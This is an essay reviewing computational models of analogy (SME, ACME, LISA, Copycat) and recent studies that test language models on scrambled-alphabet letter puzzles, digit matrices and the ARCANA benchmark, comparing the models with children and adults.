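Holyoak and Thagard, whose wartime analogy Hofstadter had criticized, took a less strict approach in ACME, a program they published in 1989. ACME builds a network with one unit for each possible pairing, such as sun with nucleus or sun with electron. Compatible pairings increase each other's activity, and competing pairings reduce it. Activity spreads until the network settles, and the pairings still active make up the analogy.

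SME requires one-to-one correspondence, while ACME favors it but lets other pressures outweigh it. Unlike SME's basic matching, ACME also favors pairings of concepts that are similar in meaning and pairings that matter to the purpose of the analogy. Taking purpose into account seems realistic, because a general and a historian comparing the same two wars want different things from the comparison and may well match the parts differently.

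The flexibility has a drawback, as Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) pointed out in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*. They describe an experiment with two pictures, one of a robot making a repair and one of a repairman working on a robot. People can match robot with robot because they look alike, or the repairing robot with the repairman because they do the same job, but they don't mix the two principles. SME produces both interpretations and gives a better score to the one based on jobs, which most people also prefer. ACME produces a single interpretation that blends the two.

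Holyoak and the psychologist John Hummel developed LISA in 1997 to explain how neurons could represent a relation, a question that SME and ACME do not address. In a neural network, a concept is typically a pattern of activity across many units. If the patterns for "sun", "planet", "heavier" and "lighter" are all active at once, the network does not record which body is heavier. Psychologists call this the binding problem. LISA solves it by having the units for "sun" fire in step with the units for "heavier", and a moment later the units for "planet" fire in step with the units for "lighter".

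LISA can cycle through only a few such pairs before they start to blur together, so it has to work through an analogy a few statements at a time, whereas SME compares everything at once. This limit makes LISA more plausible as a model of people, whose working memory is also small. LISA can also match "heavier" with "larger" despite their different names, because it represents them as overlapping patterns. It matters to the bottleneck claim because it showed that a neural network can keep track of who does what to whom, although Hummel and Holyoak still had to write the statements and choose the features of each concept by hand.

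### Copycat

Hofstadter and Mitchell's program Copycat, from the same period as SME, solves puzzles about strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to? Most people say pqrt. What about ppqqrrss? It helps to see this string as four pairs rather than eight letters, which gives ppqqrrtt. The puzzle doesn't specify that pairs are the right units, so the solver has to find a way of seeing the string that makes it like abc. Hofstadter and Mitchell built Copycat to model that process.

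The program has four parts. Its permanent knowledge is in the Slipnet, a network of concepts such as "successor", "leftmost" and "group", with links between related ones. The Workspace holds the strings and any structure the program has found in them so far. Codelets are small pieces of code that each do one minor job, such as checking whether two neighboring letters are the same, or proposing that a letter in one string corresponds to a letter in the other. The program runs many codelets in a partly random order. What they find makes some concepts in the Slipnet more active, and this launches more codelets to search for examples of those concepts. The fourth part is the temperature, a number that measures how badly the current structures fit together. The codelets act more randomly when it is high. It falls as a coherent interpretation forms, and the codelets then act less randomly.

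The best-known puzzle is also the most awkward: if abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to? Copycat can work through it as follows.

Codelets detect that abc runs upward through the alphabet and that its last letter has changed to the next one, which gives the rule "replace the rightmost letter with its successor". They also match a with x, b with y and c with z. The rule then calls for the successor of z, which doesn't exist because Copycat's alphabet doesn't loop back to a. The temperature jumps, and codelets start to break up the structures they have built.

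With more randomness in play, a codelet may now propose matching a with z, which looked pointless before. The letter a is the first in the alphabet and z is the last. The Slipnet links "first" and "last" as opposites, so the program can substitute one for the other, which Hofstadter called a slippage. This slippage makes others between opposites more likely. The letter a is leftmost in its string and z is rightmost in its own, so "leftmost" slips to "rightmost" and vice versa. Reading right from a, each letter is the successor of the one before, but reading left from z, each is the predecessor, so "successor" slips to "predecessor".

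The rule "replace the rightmost letter with its successor" becomes "replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor" when it is applied to xyz, so the x changes to w and the answer is wyz.

Few people think of the answer wyz, though many find it beautiful once they see it. Copycat rarely produces it either. In most runs the program produces xyd, because it represents the original change as "replace the last letter with d". But wyz has the lowest final temperature on average, which means that the structures behind it fit together best by the program's own measure.

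The answer also satisfies one-to-one correspondence and parallel connectivity, with a matched to z, b to y and c to x throughout. Gentner and Hofstadter therefore mostly agree on what a good finished analogy looks like, but they disagree about how anyone arrives at one.

### Who builds the description?

In 1992 Hofstadter, Robert French and the philosopher David Chalmers, then Hofstadter's student, attacked SME and similar programs. Forbus and colleagues quote their objection that such programs start from small descriptions that "have the relevant information selected and ready for immediate use". In 1995 Hofstadter made the same complaint about the wartime analogy. The three critics also claimed in 1992 that perception can't be separated from the rest of thought "even in principle", because what a person sees in a situation depends on what they are comparing it with.

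Mitchell's 2021 example is Joe Biden calling himself a bridge to a future generation of leaders. To match this with the Golden Gate Bridge, SME would need both written in logical notation. But "bridge" could be encoded as an attribute of the Golden Gate, an object with its own attributes, or a three-part relation between the structure and the land on either side. If the encoder chooses the three-part relation for the Golden Gate and a two-part relation for Biden, SME won't find the analogy. People don't seem to classify their knowledge so rigidly. If they do sort it into objects and relations, they can re-sort it when a comparison requires it.

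Forbus and colleagues' simplest reply was that two processes can depend on each other and still be separate. The heart and lungs can't work without each other, yet physiologists have learned a great deal by studying them one at a time. A mind could build a rough description, compare it with something, use the result to improve the description, and compare again. In an experiment they cited, people saw an ambiguous figure as having three prongs when it was next to a three-pronged creature, and four when it was next to a four-pronged one. The comparison changed the perception, which seems to support Hofstadter, but Forbus and colleagues argued that a cycle of describing and comparing would have the same effect. They added that even Copycat has some codelets that build descriptions and others that compare them.

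They also had a working example in PHINEAS, a program by Brian Falkenhainer that used SME as one component. PHINEAS received a description of a hot brick cooling in cold water, but had no theory of heat to explain it. It searched its stored examples for a similar case, found one in which liquid flowed through a pipe until two pressures became equal, and used SME to match the changes in the two cases. From this match, it hypothesized that something flows from the brick to the water. The analogy required a path like the pipe, which was missing from the description, so PHINEAS used its other knowledge to infer that immersion puts the brick and water in contact. It then tested the resulting theory against the observations. PHINEAS had used an analogy to enrich a description, which Chalmers, French and Hofstadter had said a separate matching module could not support.

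PHINEAS did not fully answer the complaint about ready-made descriptions. Other programs had computed many of its descriptions, but people had written those programs and had supplied PHINEAS with 174 kinds of relation and 64 general rules about the physical world. An example that Forbus and colleagues gave of SME's flexibility also supports the complaint. SME finds no match between "Fred is louder than Gina" and "Bruno is bigger than Peewee", but it does find one if the encoder writes instead that Fred's loudness is greater than Gina's and Bruno's size is greater than Peewee's. Forbus and colleagues hoped that later versions would rewrite one form as the other when necessary. Until then, the person who chose the wording had done some of the reasoning. They conceded part of this, calling Hofstadter's remark that SME knows nothing about heat or water beyond the structure of its input "a fair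 complaint for some examples".

Copycat was open to the same complaint. Its designers chose by hand which concepts could slip into which and how easily. Burns (1995) noted in a review of Hofstadter's *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* that the designers also wrote the codelets in advance. The program encodes that b follows a, but has no information about the shapes of letters, such as b's resemblance to an upside-down p. It can't learn a new concept, store an analogy for later or retrieve a source from memory.

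Forbus and colleagues made the point with another puzzle. If abc changes to abd, does "Mercury, Venus, Earth" change to "Mercury, Venus, Mars" or to "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter"? Given suitable descriptions of the alphabet and the planets, SME could match the order of the letters with the planets' order from the sun. Copycat could do so only if someone had already linked the two orderings. By their count, a typical Copycat puzzle involved nine objects and 15 relations, while a PHINEAS example about heat involved 11 objects and 88 relations. Mitchell has readily admitted most of these limits. She described Copycat's design as somewhat ad hoc and said the letters were meant only to illustrate a general theory.

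Morrison and Dietrich (1995), in *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*, called the dispute a "mistaken fight", and there is a good case for that view. SME models one step of analogy across many subjects, while Copycat models several steps in one tiny subject. Forbus and colleagues were right that matching is worth studying by itself, and Hofstadter's side was right that it is the easier part, at least for a computer. SME's own developers said something close to this when Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) listed three limits of most models of analogy, including some of their own: the analogies were small, people had written the descriptions by hand, and the models were cut off from the rest of thinking.

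### Does a machine need explicit symbols?

SME works on explicit symbols, which are statements that a person can read and edit. A language model instead represents words as long lists of numbers, which Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017) call distributed representations. If analogy requires explicit symbols, no amount of training on text will produce it, and the skeptics were right to expect a long wait for a different kind of system.

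In a 1983 paper, Gentner wrote that lists of features, and models that treat concepts as points in a space, handle attributes well but are "extremely limited" in handling relations. She was discussing the simple psychological models of the 1970s, which treated similarity as just closeness in the space. A large network does far more than measure distances, so her criticism doesn't automatically apply to it.

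Forbus and colleagues present structure-mapping theory as an account of what the mind computes, independent of any particular program, so the theory does not require readable symbols. It does require a system to keep roles apart, so that "the sun is heavier than the planet" differs from "the planet is heavier than the sun", and to match relations consistently. LISA met the first requirement with patterns of activity in a network. Mitchell reported that by 2021 researchers had also trained a deep neural network to make mappings that roughly agreed with SME's, although its input was still symbolic. So a network could in principle do structure-mapping without containing anything like SME's lists. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models do this, and the theory suggests testing whether a model confuses roles when similar objects, like the robot in the two pictures, swap places.

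Copycat reflects Hofstadter's view that a machine must instead build its description of a situation while it is making the comparison, and revise the description when the comparison fails. Explicit symbols don't guarantee this ability and can hinder it. A language model adjusts its representation of each word to the words around it, so it represents "bridge" differently in a sentence about Biden than in one about San Francisco. This removes one of the rigidities that Chalmers, French and Hofstadter criticized, but it isn't the same as noticing that a comparison has failed and starting again.

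### Why progress looked slow

*The computational modeling of analogy making* (2023) describes a 1960s program called Argus that tackled problems such as "bear is to pig as chair is to what?", with a choice of foot, table, coffee and strawberry. Another 1960s program, ANALOGY, solved puzzles about simple geometric figures from high-school intelligence tests. More than twenty years later, Falkenhainer and colleagues called progress in the field "disappointingly slow" and complained that papers often described programs that worked on only a handful of carefully chosen examples. Their own program, SME, did better, with over 40 examples. But for each new subject, somebody still had to write down what a person knows about it, in a notation that suited the program.

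Even the successful systems depended on people to prepare their input and supply their knowledge. Mitchell describes a system with SME at its core that solved 56 of the 60 problems in a standard version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver picks the figure that completes a pattern. People had divided the images into separate objects for it and supplied its vocabulary of shapes and changes. The system could not do any other task until people gave it more knowledge.

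The alternative was to let a network learn, but the results Mitchell surveyed in 2021 were not encouraging either. One network, trained on 1.2 million computer-generated puzzles in the style of Raven's test, got 63% of new ones right. The same method scored 15% on a more varied collection, barely better than guessing among the eight answers. Other networks did well on the varied collection, but researchers then found a flaw in it. Its makers had produced each wrong answer by changing one feature of the right one, so the right answer was usually the one with the most common shape, shading and size. A network shown only the eight answers, without the puzzle, scored about 90%.

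Given these two lines of work, it was reasonable to guess that machine analogy was a long way off. The hand-built programs used a plausible process but had almost no knowledge, and the networks had learned shortcuts in a single kind of puzzle. But progress on the hand-built programs mostly reflected how fast researchers could write descriptions, so it would predict when machine analogy would arrive only if people had to keep writing them.

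## Applying a known rule to an unfamiliar alphabet

Researchers have reused Hofstadter and Mitchell's letter puzzles to test language models. The puzzles consist of text, require almost no knowledge of the world, and take seconds to alter. Much of the argument since 2022 over whether language models reason by analogy has focused on one alteration, changing the order of the alphabet.

### GPT-3 against the students

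The argument began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which made a strong claim for the analogical ability of language models. Holyoak, a psychologist, had helped build ACME and LISA. The paper compared GPT-3, which had no special training for the tasks, with undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, on four kinds of analogy problem.

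Fifty-seven students worked on letter-string problems. In the simplest, they had to work out what ijkl becomes if abcd becomes abce. Harder problems had up to three complications, such as a target that ran backward or doubled each letter. Forty students worked on digit matrices, three-by-three grids of numbers with the last one missing, which Webb and colleagues had invented for the study and modeled on Raven's test. If the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, the answer is 6. Fifty-seven students did four-word verbal analogies, and 54 judged which of two stories was the better analogy to a third.

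GPT-3 beat the average student on the letter strings and the matrices. Its odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) were 1.76 times the students' on letter strings, and 1.88 times on matrices when solvers had to write the answer themselves. The best student still beat GPT-3 on the matrices, getting every one right. The students did better on the stories. In *Have humans lost their analogical edge?*, Holyoak (2025) later described GPT-3's scores as ranging from somewhat below the average student's to somewhat above.

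GPT-3's errors also seemed to count in its favor. It mostly did worse on the same types of letter string that students did worse on, with a correlation of 0.7. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, meaning that the ability had developed in training without anyone aiming for it. If they were right, Mitchell had been wrong to doubt, less than two years earlier in 2021, that systems like GPT-3 would learn to abstract from more data.

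De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated three of the experiments with another model, Mixtral-8x7B, whose weights anyone can download. They found the same pattern on the matrices and the stories, but Mixtral did not beat people on the letter strings.

### Scrambling the alphabet

The obvious worry was that GPT-3 had memorized the puzzles. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, pointed out that its training data might include many letter-string puzzles, since websites discuss them, as Webb and colleagues had acknowledged. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the training data.

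Counterfactual tasks, which change a convention but keep the reasoning the same, offer a way around this. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which gave the method its name, tested GPT-4 and other models on ordinary and altered versions of tasks such as programming and spatial reasoning. The models mostly did better than chance on the altered versions but worse than on the originals, which suggests some general skill and some reliance on familiar conventions.

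A letter puzzle is easy to adapt to an unfamiliar alphabet. Suppose the alphabet runs m, q, a, t, z, and mqa becomes mqt. What does qat become? The solver has to notice that t comes straight after a in this alphabet, so the rule is "replace the last letter with the next one". The last letter of qat is t and the next one is z, so the answer is qaz. A solver who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would write qau, and one who read the rule as "replace the last letter with t" would leave qat unchanged. Any child who knows the alphabet can follow the rule, and only the order of the letters is new.

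A model may do badly only because it has not understood the new alphabet, so researchers also check this directly by asking, for example, which letter follows t in that alphabet.

Hodel and West shuffled all 26 letters and, in the same problems, made the rule jump two places instead of one. GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six rules. It held up on the other two, deleting a repeated letter and sorting, which only require removing or rearranging letters already on the page. Before testing any people, Hodel and West showed the puzzles to Webb, who expected people to find them much harder too. But 121 University of Washington students did about as well on the altered puzzles as on the originals.

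Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran the fullest version of the test. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, and also made alphabets out of symbols. They compared 263 people, recruited online, with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People scored about the same on every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became stranger and did worst with symbols.

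The human advantage shrank on harder puzzles. With one twist, people's accuracy fell to 36% and GPT-4's to 27%. With three, people scored 26% and GPT-4 20%. People also became considerably less accurate when a puzzle combined symbols with a single twist. Lewis and Mitchell found that people reliably apply an easy rule to a new alphabet, but that neither people nor models are very good at applying a complicated one.

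Webb and colleagues had defended their original claim by saying that the digit matrices, at least, were new and could not have been in GPT-3's training data. Lewis and Mitchell therefore altered those as well, by moving the blank. GPT-4 got 81.0% right when the missing number was in the bottom right corner, as in the original study, and 47.7% when it could be anywhere. People's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 had no trouble identifying where the blank was. Its accuracy may have fallen because filling in the last cell amounts to predicting how a text continues, which GPT-4 was trained to do, while filling in a middle cell does not. If so, a problem's layout can help a model in a way that people don't need, even when the problem is new to the model.

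But when Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits with symbols and left the blank in the corner, GPT-4 still scored 79%. A model that had only memorized number patterns should have done worse.

Lewis and Mitchell also tested GPT-4 and 245 people on the 18 story problems from the original study. GPT-4 chose correctly in all 18 when the right story came first and in 13 when it came second. People chose correctly 78% of the time in either order. When the correct story was reworded so that it no longer followed the source sentence by sentence, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. With only 18 stories, they could not tell whether GPT-4's drop was really larger than people's.

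In the University of Amsterdam's *Why GPT can't think like humans* (2025), Lewis and Mitchell concluded more broadly that GPT models often rely on "superficial patterns rather than deep comprehension". The effects of moving the blank and changing the order of the stories fit that description well. Applying it to language models in general was already risky, because they had tested only models from 2022 and 2023 and had asked for an immediate answer, while people could take their time. They left reasoning models for later work, saying that Webb and colleagues had originally proposed a test that used a simple question with no coaching.

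### Was it only counting?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that solving the scrambled puzzles requires working out the positions of letters in an unfamiliar list, and that language models were known to be bad at counting. Poor scores might therefore reflect that weakness rather than an inability to make analogies.

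Webb and colleagues tested this with Hodel and West's scrambled alphabet, using a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. They also had 99 people solve puzzles in which the letters were neighbors in the new alphabet, and 97 others solve puzzles in which the letters were two steps apart. GPT-4 without code got 21.7% right, while GPT-4 with code did about as well as the people. When the code-running version was told not to use code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code rather than from another feature of the upgrade. GPT-4 did slightly better when it could write out its reasoning in words, but it still scored well below people.

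The preprint of this reply, by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), includes a puzzle with a scrambled alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t. Given that qahv becomes qahm, GPT-4 had to work out what kwbf becomes. It wrote a few lines of code to look up each letter's place in the alphabet, found that the last letter had moved from place 15 to place 17, applied the same step of two to f, and answered kwbt. Nobody had told it to convert letters to numbers or mentioned that position mattered. On one type of puzzle with steps of two, it got nine out of ten wrong. It had not used code to measure the step in those nine, but it had in the one it got right.

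Lewis and Mitchell were not persuaded. They wrote that a solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first, only what "next" and "previous" mean in the list provided. They also pointed out that Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed the letter puzzles to avoid arithmetic. The second point is weak, since a designer's intentions can't settle what a correct answer shows about the solver. The first is stronger, because in their direct checks GPT-4 was right every time it was asked for the next letter in a scrambled alphabet.

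Yet Webb and colleagues found that when they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the scrambled alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time. The two findings are compatible. To solve the puzzle about qat, the solver has to recognize that t follows a in the new alphabet and then find what follows t. GPT-4 could do the second step. It may often have failed at the first, although stating a distance as a number is not quite the same as seeing that one letter follows another.

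Whether that failure counts against GPT-4's ability to make analogies depends on a long-running dispute over whether analogy includes working out how to describe the situations being compared. If analogy only means matching situations that somebody has already described, GPT-4 failed at an earlier step, spotting the relation between a and t. Hofstadter held that seeing the relation is central to analogy, and on his view GPT-4 failed at analogy and the code did part of it. Webb and colleagues defended the use of code even on Hofstadter's view, arguing that people also solve hard problems by recasting them in a familiar form and that GPT-4 had chosen by itself to recast letters as numbers.

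The reply refutes the idea that GPT-4 could only recite. Hodel and West's problems had been public since 2023, so Webb and colleagues made up a second scrambled alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did just as well on it. But the reply doesn't support the original claim about GPT-3, which couldn't run code and failed on the scrambled puzzles. It also shows what the model can do with a tool for running code, not what it can do alone. That hardly matters for a forecast about what machines will be able to do, since people use tools too, but it matters a lot for a claim that the model reasons as people do. Webb and colleagues conceded that people don't write code to count the items in a list.

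### Children, adults and four models

If years of schooling make the scrambled puzzles easy for people, children should find them harder. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) compared 42 children aged seven to nine and 62 adults with four models, each run about 55 times: Anthropic's Claude-3.5, Google's Gemma-2 27B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1 405B.

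Everyone solved five short puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, then the same five in the Greek alphabet, then the same five in a list of keyboard symbols. The children heard that the Greek letters and the symbols were a secret code. The models got the Greek letters spelled out as words, and each model could see its earlier answers, so that it had the same chance to learn along the way as the people had. The average scores were as follows:

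| Solver | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude-3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o nearly matched the adults in the ordinary alphabet and scored well below the children with symbols. The children were mediocre at the puzzles, but changing the alphabet did not affect their scores. That consistency is better evidence that people can apply a known rule to an unfamiliar alphabet than a high adult score would be, because it can't be due to general cleverness.

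Stevenson and colleagues then tested each rule separately. The models could double a symbol in any alphabet, which takes no knowledge of the alphabet's order, but they had trouble stepping backward or jumping two places in an alphabet of symbols. Claude-3.5's results are evidence against the counting explanation, which these failures otherwise seem to support. When asked directly which symbol came one or two places before or after another, Claude-3.5 did about as well as with ordinary letters, but it didn't use that information in the analogies, where its score still fell.

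The models and people also made different mistakes. If ab becomes acc, then gh should become gii, but the models sometimes copied letters from the example instead of following the rule, giving answers such as gcc. These literal answers made up between 5% and 21% of a model's responses, while people never gave them. Children's wrong answers were often much further from the right one, which suggests that they had lost track of the puzzle or were guessing.

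Stevenson and colleagues proposed that a language model needs to have stored an alphabet during training, and can't build a usable representation of a new one from a list in the question. They also asked whether coping with unfamiliar domains is what separates human general intelligence from the artificial kind. That is close to a bottleneck claim, but their experiment can't support it, because they limited each model's answer to ten tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). This left no room for written reasoning, such as working through the list step by step, which a person can do silently. The models also dated from 2024, although the paper appeared in a journal in 2026.

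The lag was typical of the field. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, rated language models on analogy using results from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and noted that nobody had yet systematically tested newer systems such as GPT-5.2 on analogy tasks.

### The results from November 2026

*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) partly fills that gap by running the scrambled-alphabet test from the 2025 reply on five newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and four from Chinese companies. The test has six rules: extend a sequence, replace the last letter with a later one, replace the first letter with an earlier one, delete a repeated letter, repair a sequence with a wrong letter in it, and sort. For each rule, each model configuration was given 100 puzzles with neighboring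 letters and 100 with steps of two, or 1,200 puzzles per configuration.

| Model | Neighboring letters | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

In the 2025 reply, people had averaged 51.5% on the puzzles with steps of two. Four of the five models scored higher, and GLM-5.3 scored much lower.

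GPT-4 without code had scored about 22% on puzzles from the same alphabet. GPT-5.4, a predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, got about 98% less than three years later, and Long and colleagues mention no code tool. If GPT-5.4 didn't use one, the objection that language models need code to handle a new alphabet no longer applies to the best of them. Longer reasoning seems to be part of the explanation. With neighboring letters, GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% at its lowest effort setting and 99.17% at its highest. But GLM-5.3 took the longest over each puzzle, about a minute on average, and got the fewest right.

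The differences between models are now as interesting as the gap between models and people. Of the five large language models, one nearly always applied the rule to the unfamiliar alphabet, while another failed more than two-thirds of the time on the harder set. It is now wrong to say in general that language models can or can't do this.

The models had the most trouble with repairing a sequence. With steps of two, Kimi-K3 got 48% of these puzzles right, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. In the 2024 preprint, GPT-4 with code missed all 20 of its repair puzzles, perhaps partly because of how the puzzles were designed. In an example from Lewis and Mitchell that uses the ordinary alphabet, bfghi becomes efghi, and the solver has to change hirkl in the same way. The intended rule is to fix the letter that is out of order, which gives hijkl. But "replace the first letter with e" fits the example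 equally well, and gives eirkl. Of GPT-4's 20 wrong repairs, 16 followed a valid rule of this less abstract kind. Long and colleagues accepted only one answer to each puzzle, so Qwen3.8-27B may have scored 3% because it couldn't repair a sequence or because it usually preferred the literal rule. Preferring literal rules is a real difference from most people, who would still choose the intended rule, but it isn't an inability to follow a rule in a new alphabet.

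### What the new scores settle

Long and colleagues used a single scrambled alphabet, which Hodel and West had published with their code in 2023. Models trained since then may have seen it. This weakens the case against Stevenson and colleagues, who could argue that the best model has memorized this alphabet too. Memorization seems unlikely to explain most of that model's score, because the other four models presumably also trained on huge amounts of public text and did far worse, and because GPT-5.4 improved when it reasoned for longer. But Webb and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a new alphabet in 2024. A similar test of the 2026 models would take an afternoon.

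The comparison with people is less exact than it looks. Long and colleagues tested no people, and the 51.5% figure comes from 97 online participants who each received three dollars for six puzzles and had at most ten minutes. Hodel and West report that their students handled steps of two in the same alphabet about as well as ordinary puzzles. GPT-5.4's score of 97% therefore doesn't show that it is twice as good as a person who is trying hard, though its few remaining errors can't be a sign that it lacks something ordinary people have.

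Some of the earlier objections remain open because nobody in this exchange has tested the newer models on them. Long and colleagues tested the six rules one at a time, without the twists that both people and GPT-4 failed to handle. They didn't include alphabets made of symbols, on which the 2024 models did worst. They also didn't move the blank in a matrix or change the order of the stories, the changes that made GPT-4 look most dependent on a problem's layout. GPT-5.4's success with letters makes success on these variants likely, but GPT-4's results are a reason not to assume it. Using symbols in the matrices didn't affect GPT-4's performance, but moving the blank lowered its score by over 30 points.

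The letter puzzles count against the slowness claim. Mitchell helped invent them as a small model of human analogy-making, and in 2024 she and Lewis used altered versions to argue that language models lacked the human ability to apply a rule in unfamiliar settings. On the alteration that started the dispute, the best model closed the gap within about three years, and it was still a language model, with more training in reasoning. A skeptic can fairly answer that the puzzles test only a small part of analogy, because each one gives the solver the alphabet, the source, the target and the instruction to use one change as a guide to the other. Holyoak, who had argued for the models from the start, made the same reservation in 2025. He wrote that the models of the time could solve an analogy that a person set them, but that no AI had yet noticed unprompted that one thing might help in understanding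 another.

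## Finding and using analogies between distant subjects

Holyoak's reservation goes back to experiments he helped run in 1980, which separated retrieving a source from mapping it onto the target. People are much worse at retrieving a source than at mapping it.

### The doctor and the general

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle that the psychologist Karl Duncker had devised decades earlier. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumor. Strong rays would destroy the tumor but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weak rays would destroy neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

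Some of the students first read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. The roads to it had mines that only a large force would set off. The general split the army into small groups and sent each down a different road, so that they all reached the fortress together. The fortress corresponds to the tumor, the army to the rays and the roads to the directions the rays could come from. The match is imperfect because a large force would suffer the damage, whereas strong rays would cause it, but most students managed despite this difference. Only 8% of those who had read no story thought of using several rays, compared with 76% of those who had the story in front of them and knew that it might help.

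In another experiment, students memorized the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, then got the tumor problem. When the instructions mentioned that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 of 12 students solved it. Without that sentence, 3 of 15 did, and Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of the three had noticed the connection. Both groups remembered the story equally well, recalling about 33 of its 43 statements. The students who failed could presumably have mapped the story onto the tumor problem, but they didn't think of it.

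Gick and Holyoak then made the task easier by leaving out the irrelevant stories. This time 43% of students found the solution before any hint, and 76% had found it by the end. It made no difference whether students read the story before starting the tumor problem or halfway through, when its relevance ought to have been most obvious.

These groups were small, but the pattern has held up. Pedone, Hummel and Holyoak (2001), in *The use of diagrams in analogical problem solving*, put the usual solution rates at about 10% with no story, 30% with the story and 80% after a hint. They replaced the story with a diagram of arrows converging on a point. Students who had seen the diagram did no better than students who had seen nothing, but most of them solved the problem after a hint. When the arrows moved on the screen, 55% solved it without a hint. So how a person first takes in a source affects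 whether they think of it later. Surface similarity matters too. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) reported that people transfer a solution unprompted much less often when the two problems come from different subjects and don't look alike.

People often miss distant analogies that they are able to use. A skeptic who says general AI must reliably find the right source in a distant subject is asking for something most people can't do.

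### ARCANA

*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, October 2026) comes closer to testing retrieval than the letter puzzles do. Its 200 tasks look like ordinary ARC puzzles, but each rule comes from something in the real world, such as pulleys, candles, cats or the orbits of planets.

In one task, teal cells stand for ice, red cells for hot water and blue cells for cold water. Ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the melted ice and hot water turn into an equal number of cold-water cells. Nobody tells the solver that the grid is about ice. A person who thinks of melting can guess most of the rule at once, while someone who doesn't has to work out from the colors alone which cells change and how many should be blue.

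Eighty undergraduates at Chinese universities gave 1,659 usable answers. They had one attempt at each task and got 58.35% exactly right, and 93.5% of the tasks were solved by at least two people. Four language models had twelve attempts each, spread over four prompts. Half of the attempts used prompts that included pictures of the grids and asked for a real-world analogy.

| Model | Solved in at least one of twelve attempts | Average for a single attempt | Tasks with a right analogy |
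|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 48.33% | 17.03% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.19% | 8.57% | 91.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.66% | 4.39% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.18% | 1.71% | 37.5% |

People's 58.35% should be compared with the models' single-attempt scores, which makes the models look worse than they first appear. GPT 5.2's twelve attempts also cost more per task than the human answers, at $11.84 against $6.93.

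Chen and colleagues concluded that analogical reasoning is a "meaningful bottleneck" for performance on their test. Their best evidence comes from the pulley tasks, which depend on a fixed ratio between two distances, as when a rope moves twice as far as the load it lifts. Gemini 3 Pro found the right analogy for all of them and solved 67%. GPT 5.2, the stronger model overall, found it for none and solved none. But the test has only 200 tasks in 35 categories, an average of fewer than six per category, so 67% may be just two tasks out of three.

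The last column of the table suggests the opposite. Gemini found a correct analogy for 183 of the 200 tasks but still solved fewer than a third. It mostly failed after finding the analogy, when it had to turn "this is melting" into an exact rule and write out every cell. When Chen and colleagues allowed small errors, its score rose from 29.19% to 43.06%. Grok solved a larger share of the test than it found correct analogies for, so some tasks must be solvable by ordinary pattern-finding. Chen and colleagues say that a solver can get even their most abstract task right by noticing that the number of purple cells never changes. They based that task on Kepler's second law, that the line from a planet to the sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

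For humans, too, giving a right analogy was only loosely connected to giving a right answer, with a correlation of 0.391 (0 would mean no connection and 1 a perfect one). People often saw what a task was about and then made a mistake in the grid. The correlation also doesn't show that the analogy led to the answer. Participants could write their description after finishing the grid, and having already worked out the rule would make it easier to say what it resembles.

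There are also reasons not to read too much into the models' low scores:

- All four models date from late 2025, so they were nearly a year old when the results appeared.
- Chen and colleagues left each model's reasoning effort at its default. Claude Opus 4.5 used less than a third as many tokens per task as GPT 5.2, which may explain some of its very low score, though Grok used the most by far and came third.
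- The models had to write out whole grids without running code, while people had an editor that could copy, rotate and mirror parts of a drawing, and up to 120 hours to finish.
- One member of the team judged every analogy and every slip. The strict scores don't depend on that judgment, but the pulley result and the correlation do.

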